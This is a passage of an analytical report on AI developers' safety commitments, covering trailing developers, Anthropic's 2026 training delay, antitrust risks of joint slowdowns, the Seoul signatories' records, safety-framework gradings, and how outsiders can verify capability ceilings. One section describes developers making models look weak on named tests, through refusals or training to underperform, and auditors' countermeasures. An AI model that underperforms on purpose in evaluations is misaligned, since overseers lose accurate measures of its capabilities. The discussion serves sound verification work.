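The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that other companies will find it hard to catch up. When several leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment "to consolidate their market position", The Indian Express reports in *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Mistral and the Chinese government both have an obvious interest in raising this concern, but that doesn't make it unreasonable.

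How well a follower limits the leaders' power depends on what it has promised:

- Under a moving lag of a year, it can sell roughly what the leaders sold a year ago. That keeps down the price of older capabilities, but a hospital or government that needs the newest ones still has to go to a leader.
- Under a fixed ceiling, it becomes a weaker competitor every year and eventually stops mattering.
- Under a full scaling policy, or light tests with a trigger, it may catch up if its safeguards keep pace. Both leave room for a real challenger.
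- Under product safety and legal duties alone, it has the most freedom to compete, until it reaches a legal threshold.

A one-year lag also matters more if progress speeds up. If the leaders' models begin to do most of the research on their successors, a company with a year's lead might become impossible to catch. This strengthens the case for close followers, but it makes a close race more dangerous because the leaders would have less time to check each model.

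Some of this conflict is avoidable. A follower can compete with the leaders on price and quality while keeping its weights secure and watching for misuse. This would give customers another supplier without giving criminals an unmonitored model. But a closed follower can't guarantee that nobody will ever cut off access, and that guarantee is the main reason some customers and governments want open weights.

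### When cautious developers slow down and others don't

If cautious developers slow down while others rush ahead, the least careful companies may end up with the most powerful models. That worry led METR to suggest its exception, which lets a developer keep scaling past its own safety limits because of the risk from others.

The conditions for using the exception are strict. The developer must first have campaigned intensively for government action, and it must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the exception, and admit to them that the danger is immediate and includes its own systems. It must also keep testing rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

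The exception makes some sense for a company near the lead. If that company stops scaling, a reckless rival might reach a decisive capability first, and a careful company might handle that capability better. This argument doesn't apply to a company in twentieth place. If it resumes scaling, the reckless leader is still ahead, and there are two dangerous models instead of one. A trailing developer that copies METR's components into its own policy should therefore leave the exception out.

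A developer may object that its customers will move to a less careful competitor. Suppose Heron, the invented European company, holds back a model because it is too good at hacking, and half its customers switch to an open-weight model that is just as good. Heron has lost money and the world is no safer. Heron doesn't need METR's exception to deal with this, because its own policy can allow a release if it shows that the model adds nothing to what people can already download. If Heron can't show that, releasing the model would make things worse, and its competitors' behaviour wouldn't justify doing so.

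### What a six-week delay buys

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is an unusually clear example of a company slowing down by itself. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race.

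The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model and got a very different answer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 42-day delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is still well under a week because Anthropic postponed one training run while the rest of its research continued.

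Repeated delays have a larger effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

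Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They consider a four-month delay far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. They explain that during the waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

These figures all come from one family of models and are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer slowdown, so its view that this one is inadequate is unsurprising. But the basic reasoning is sound, because a company that stops one activity and continues the others loses less than the full six weeks.

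The estimate suggests that a trailing developer can do almost nothing to slow the frontier. If a six-week delay at Anthropic slows it by two or three days, the same delay at a company whose work the leaders barely use would slow it hardly at all. A developer that promises to stay behind shouldn't claim that it is giving the world more time by slowing the frontier.

A trailing developer's delays can still be useful. Lifland's estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, but with an open-weight model, the date when people can use those capabilities without supervision also matters, and a follower can have much more influence over that date than a leader. Suppose a laboratory holds back its weights for d days, and another laboratory would publish an equally dangerous model t days after the first one's original release date. Unsupervised access is then delayed by the smaller of d and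 t. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for six weeks, defenders would have gained all 42 days if no competitor had published a similar model in that time, or 14 days if a competitor had published one after two weeks.

Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, which could make the next model less dangerous even if it arrives at nearly the same time. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the six weeks were wasted. A trailing developer could use a delay in the same way, for example to hire the security staff it should have hired earlier.

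The estimate also suggests that if most research continues during a delay, a careful company may lose somewhat less ground to reckless ones than METR feared. Its next product may still reach customers six weeks late.

### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Some safety costs are the same for every company, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The basic full policy would cost roughly $2 million a year, which is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion.

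Cheaper training makes the problem worse. Pistillo observed in January 2025 that falling costs were increasing the number of frontier developers, citing DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. A $2 million safety programme would have added 36% to that, compared with about 7% for Heron's model. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research before the training run, so the real percentage would have been lower, but still far higher than OpenAI's.

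This gives some support to the charge that leading companies favour safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The American rules, however, mostly avoid burdening small developers, since California's framework duty and the White House accord both leave them out. The law that Amodei proposed in November would also cover frontier companies but not smaller ones, as Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That proposal would be a poor way for Anthropic to keep small competitors out, because it would cost Anthropic money and spare them.

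Critics reply that exemptions can be removed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic who accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but opposed it because a regulator could change the thresholds. That concern is reasonable, but it is about what a future official might do.

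Costs can also reach exempt companies indirectly. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises businesses that use frontier models to check their contracts for new safety and reporting duties, so a start-up that builds on one of these models may have to meet some of those duties. The criticism is stronger in Europe, where the threshold is low enough to cover a company like Heron, with a turnover of €45 million.

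But if small companies are exempt, and leaders pay for safeguards while followers don't, the followers can charge less and some customers will move to models with weaker protections. This is a problem for the fourth proposal in particular, because a developer that relies only on legal duties gains most from the exemptions.

Light tests with a trigger cost a new company almost nothing at first, but the cost rises sharply once the company passes the trigger. A company just below the trigger would have a reason to test less rigorously or delay an improvement. Legislators could make the increase more gradual by phasing in the duties.

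A voluntary commitment can't by itself keep anyone out of the market, but it could become a barrier if large customers or governments began to require it, especially if the leading companies had written the standard to suit themselves. Small developers therefore have a good reason to help write these standards, even if their current models are too weak for them to matter yet.

### Promises made alone and promises made together

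American antitrust law generally lets a company decide on its own to develop AI more slowly. If rivals agree to slow down together, their customers lose the better products that competition would have brought, and the agreement may be illegal even if they sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 depends on this difference. Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and formed that agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. They also cite the employees' letter from July.

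The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", not to any of the companies slowing down on its own. The court would have to decide whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. Amodei had seen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the companies could start without one.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and doesn't say how many gave each answer, so the article is more useful for the arguments than as a measure of opinion.

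The experts disagreed about whether a court could take safety into account. Some thought the "rule of reason", under which courts examine an agreement's actual effects on competition, could already deal with genuine safety work. One doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

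Officials have been more relaxed about sharing technical information. Mondaq describes a 2014 government statement that companies could usually share details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development, capabilities or release dates. More guidance may follow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

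For trailing developers, whether a promise is made alone or by agreement therefore matters as much as its content. Heron can announce on its own that it will stay a year behind the best public models, because it can measure the gap from published scores. If Heron and four competitors agreed to stay a year behind, they would be doing roughly what the plaintiffs accuse the leaders of. Their small size might not protect them, because courts can condemn an open agreement to limit competition without measuring its effect on the market. It would look even worse if a leader paid Heron to stay behind.

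The same five companies would face much less risk under competition law if they shared newly discovered jailbreaks or the results of tests on a reference model, then each decided separately what to release.

A promise to slow down only if rivals do is also legally risky, because it can look like an invitation to make a deal. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge had this condition, according to Tech Trenches, but the company undertook the November delay alone. Acting alone is legally safer, but it leaves a company exposed to the reckless competitors METR was worried about. A law that bound every developer would solve both problems, and the plaintiffs in the September case don't object to AI companies asking Congress for one.

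## Whether such commitments are kept and can be checked

A company that makes its promise alone avoids antitrust trouble but has no partner to hold it to its word. The best evidence on how such promises fare comes from the Seoul commitments, because 20 companies signed the same text and each had to produce the same kind of document.

### The record of the Seoul signatories

The signatories' safety frameworks were due in February 2025. METR's list showed eleven frameworks earlier in 2025 and twelve by December, with the addition of Nvidia's. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades nine AI companies, has more recent information on some of the signatories.

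| Signatory | What it published | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Framework | All five had revised it by June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia | Framework | No revision listed by December 2025 |
| G42 | Framework | First version still on its website in May 2026 |
| Magic | Framework | Planned an update in September 2026 |
| Naver | Framework | Replaced it in July 2026 with a policy for services |
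| Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Nothing | Still nothing in June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Still nothing in December 2025 |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | No severe-risk framework by December 2025 |
| Samsung | A safety framework for AI on its devices | No severe-risk framework by December 2025 |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all published a framework. Of the other twelve signatories, which trail the frontier, only four did.

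The eight companies probably missed the deadline because they saw no penalty for doing so. Some may also have thought that the definition of "frontier AI" exempted them, although the duty to publish applied to every signatory. Cost is an unlikely explanation, since a framework is inexpensive to write.

Mistral has accepted a legal duty but broken a voluntary promise. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework from any developer with a model above the EU's threshold. The developer must send that framework to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish it in full. IBM has also signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which is far more drastic than a safety framework, but the company hasn't published the framework.

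Some companies that published documents still did not meet every part of the commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories on every component nine days after the deadline. Ten had fallen short on at least one, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. Six signatories received an F, the same number that had no severe-risk framework at the time. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and the graders found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

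No official body tracked whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes the summits as still dependent on informal arrangements and an improvised secretariat. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cites a tracker run by the Midas Project, a non-profit. A small company that broke its commitments therefore faced scrutiny from a few non-profits with no power over it.

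### How the policies score

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria for judging the quality of published policies, in three groups: effectiveness (would the policy keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?), adherence (will the company follow it?) and assurance (can outsiders tell whether the policy is effective and will be followed?). Graders mark a policy from A to F on each criterion, using 21 more specific indicators, such as whether the policy includes safety margins.

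Outside researchers can apply the rubric by filling in a survey or by holding a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. A third method is an audit, in which the grader sees confidential documents and interviews key staff. Only an audit gives much direct evidence of whether developers keep their commitments, and the main published gradings are not audits.

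SaferAI's study is the most detailed of these gradings. Stelling and colleagues scored each of their 65 criteria from 0% to 100%. One researcher proposed a score and two others reviewed it. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Their scores make it possible to compare the small developers with the rest:

| Area | G42 | Magic, Naver and Cohere, average | Other eight companies, average |
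|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Governance | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 22% |

Magic, Naver and Cohere score less than half as much as the larger companies in every area. G42 scores slightly above the larger companies' average, but it had help from METR and SaferAI itself. With that kind of help, another trailing developer could probably write a policy as good as Microsoft's or Amazon's.

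The small developers also lead on a few individual criteria. Naver's 2024 policy gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, and scored 90% for this, the same as OpenAI. G42 scored 90% for external audits, more than any other company.

These scores are for documents, and a company could get a high mark for a threshold it had set far too high. They also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

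The Future of Life Institute graded conduct as well as documents. Its staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Here are four of the companies that trail, with Anthropic, the overall winner, for comparison:

| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
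|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F | F |

The trailing companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them, and on preparing for existential risks. Z.ai and Alibaba do best on current harms, where both score above Meta's D-. This suggests they pay some attention to product safety but do little about catastrophes. Neither has published a safety framework, so even their D- for frameworks is generous. The institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

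Of the four companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some of the 37 indicators. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether its leaders endorsed the call to ban superintelligence. A company can reasonably decline to do either. But Mistral promised to publish a framework, so it can't blame the institute's preferences for a low mark on that.

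It is harder to say whether trailing companies are getting worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. Since then, Z.ai has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. But the institute has added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower average reflects a change at the company or a stricter reviewer.

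Companies that are rich or close to the frontier can get poor grades too. xAI received an F overall, and its published framework scored 5% for treating risks in SaferAI's study, the lowest of the twelve. Trailing developers do worse on average, but results vary a lot among companies with similar resources.

### Promises that companies rewrote

The early scaling policies included a promise to stop. In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, called such commitments "costly signals" that the developers were serious, but warned that the commitments' success depended on the developers' good faith.

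Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic turned binding commitments, including the decision to consider a pause, into recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone.

The argument for the change is that if a cautious company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. The same worry was behind the exception METR proposed in 2023, but that exception had strict conditions and did not remove the commitment. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contains a similar argument, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless other developers adopt them too.

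Critics on the institute's panel called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitment. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

The critics are right that Anthropic's promise to pause would have mattered most when competitors pressed ahead, which is the situation in which it lapses. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it was always likely that some of them would not stop. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, and in November 2026 it delayed a training run for six weeks although no rule required it to. The delay shows that a company can be cautious without a promise, but nobody could have counted on it in advance.

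xAI's revision is less defensible. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders lost the standard they could have used to judge it.

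Policies can also change faster than outsiders can follow. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Some of these revisions may be improvements, but a customer who read the policy that January would have had to reread it several times by the end of the year to keep up.

A smaller company would probably find it easier to break or rewrite a promise. When Anthropic withdrew its central safety promise, the reversal made the news, and critics were still attacking it months later. Yet the company kept its overall grade and its first place in the institute's index. A company that few people follow can expect even milder consequences.

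Smaller companies also have less money to spend on a promise that becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic could absorb a six-week delay. A start-up with four months of cash left might go bankrupt if it waited for a better security system, and its investors would press it to release the model.

The pressure to break a commitment comes at different times for different types of commitment. Under a full policy or light tests, it comes suddenly, when a model reaches a threshold or trigger and the developer may have to hold back its best product. Under a fixed ceiling, it builds up year by year. A moving lag lasts only as long as the company is content to follow, and Microsoft changed its mind within months. Legal duties are the hardest to abandon, because a company can't change the law by itself.

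The 20 signatories provide no direct evidence about ceilings or lags, because the Seoul commitments did not require any company to stay behind the frontier. But they show how promises usually fail. Companies openly missed a public deadline or changed a public document, so better monitoring would have made little difference. Monitoring matters more for promises about what a company does inside its own laboratory.

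### What outsiders can check

| Promise | Evidence available to outsiders | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling or moving lag | Test scores of released models | Unreleased models and hidden abilities |
| Light tests with a trigger | The developer's scores, and repeat tests after release | A trigger that the developer passes in private |
| Full scaling policy | Audit reports and published evaluations | Weak tests, poor security, informal exceptions |
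| Product safety and legal duties | Complaints, incidents and regulators' findings | A dangerous model inside a harmless product |

A ceiling on the capabilities of released models is the easiest promise to check. If Heron promises that its models will never score above 40% on a named hacking test, anyone with access to a model can run the test. Competitors have a good reason to run it, since they would benefit from showing that Heron had broken its promise.

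Even this simple check has to account for sampling error. On a test with n questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of p has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). If Heron's model has a true rate of 40% and the test has 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing Heron should declare a breach only if the score is above about 43.6%. On a test with 100 questions, the threshold would be about 48%. Many tests of specialised skills are short, so a developer should either let the auditor repeat the test with fresh questions or set its internal limit several points below the public one.

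A moving lag is harder to verify because the auditor needs an old score as well as a new one. If a company has withdrawn last year's best model from sale, nobody can retest it under today's conditions. An open-weight reference model avoids this problem because the auditor can keep a copy.

A developer that has committed to a capability ceiling also has a reason to make its model look weak. It can let the model refuse hacking questions, give it few tools, or train it to do badly on the test named in the commitment. An auditor can counter this by rewriting the questions, adding private tests, and fine-tuning a copy of the model to cooperate. These steps are much easier with open weights. With a closed model, the auditor needs special access, which the developer can refuse.

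Even if the developer names its tests in advance, its models can improve in areas that nobody tests. The auditor should therefore be free to add a test without warning.

Unreleased models are harder to check because outsiders can't download them, but training them leaves records. Heron's model took 15 million chip-hours, or about 7,000 chips running for three months. If Heron rents its chips, the cloud company will have a record of that use, and Heron could let an auditor compare the record with its list of declared models. The auditor would notice a large unexplained training run but might miss a small one, which could still produce a capable model with distillation or better algorithms.

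Light tests that trigger a full policy share these weaknesses. They also rely on the developer to report a score that only it knows before release, even when that score would bring it more work. Magic, for example, has not published its LiveCodeBench score. If developers committed to publishing every score within a fixed time, including the low ones, that would solve most of this, because failing to publish would then count as a breach.

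Full policies depend on audits, which vary widely. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the company had run its bioweapons tests on time without assessing whether the tests were any good. G42 promised annual audits of whether it follows its framework and, separately, outside advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The second promise matters more for safety because a company can fully follow a procedure even when the procedure is poor.

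Auditors also have to be free to report bad news. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about financial and governance ties with their evaluators, which is sensible because an auditor may be reluctant to criticize a company it depends on for its next contract.

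Even diligent outsiders can't see how companies carry out some parts of a full policy. The institute couldn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The secrecy is partly justified, since details could help thieves. An auditor could try to break in and publish only whether it succeeded. For an open-weight laboratory, protecting the weights matters only until it releases them.

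Product safety commitments are easier to check when the people affected can see the failure. A patient may notice a wrong dose, and a rejected applicant may complain about a hiring tool. But Naver itself decides each service's risk level, and a bad classification may not produce any complaints. Somebody also has to test a model to find out whether it could help someone make a virus, because a lack of complaints is not evidence either way.

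### What makes a promise binding

Suppose a company would gain G by secretly breaking its promise, outsiders would notice with probability p, and the company would then lose C. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when p × C is larger than G.

Suppose Heron could earn an extra €5 million by exceeding its ceiling, but would lose contracts worth €15 million if customers found out. Breaking the promise would lose it money on average if the chance of discovery were above one in three. With a released model and a public test, discovery is almost certain. With an unreleased model that only its engineers use, the chance might be 10%, making the expected loss €1.5 million, which is less than the €5 million gain. Heron would then need a more thorough audit or a heavier penalty to have a financial reason to keep its promise.

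Public tests and audits raise p. The law, contracts and investors can raise C.

Consumer-protection law can make a voluntary statement enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. For example, after the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company agreed to an official order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

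CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as part of an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation shows that a regulator can ask about safety practices without a special AI law, though a subpoena doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

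FTC enforcement works best for precise claims such as "Our model scored below 40% on this test", because a vague one like "We take catastrophic risks seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less, or to write "we aim to" instead of "we will". That protects the company but makes the policy less useful to everyone else. The FTC would also find it hard to collect a penalty from a foreign laboratory that releases its model weights for free and has no American business.

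A contract can be stricter. Heron's customers could insist on a right to cancel if Heron exceeds its ceiling, and a hospital could require a year's notice of any change to its safety policy. Heron also couldn't escape the contract by openly revising the policy on its website. But the parties can agree to change a contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they removed the limits on Microsoft's training. People outside the contract, such as the possible victims of a cyberattack, usually have no say.

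Investors can make a developer more or less likely to keep its safety commitments. A company that sells shares to the public may face lawsuits if it misleads shareholders about its safety practices, so it has a reason to describe them accurately. But it can also warn in its prospectus that it may abandon a costly commitment, and investors who want growth may even welcome that. A small developer that wants a durable promise could write it into its financing agreements before it takes the money, while it still has some power to choose its investors.

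Whistleblowers matter most for what public tests can't cover, such as an unreleased model, a skipped test or a rewritten result. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they encourage staff to speak up. G42 and Anthropic each scored 90%, since both allow anonymous reports of non-compliance. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Eight companies scored 10% or less. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

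Anonymity is harder to provide in a small company. If only three people worked on the biology tests, the chief executive can easily guess who reported a missing result. A small developer should let employees report to someone outside the company, such as its auditor or a regulator. That person also needs the authority to ask for the records, because just passing the complaint back to the chief executive wouldn't protect the employee who made it.
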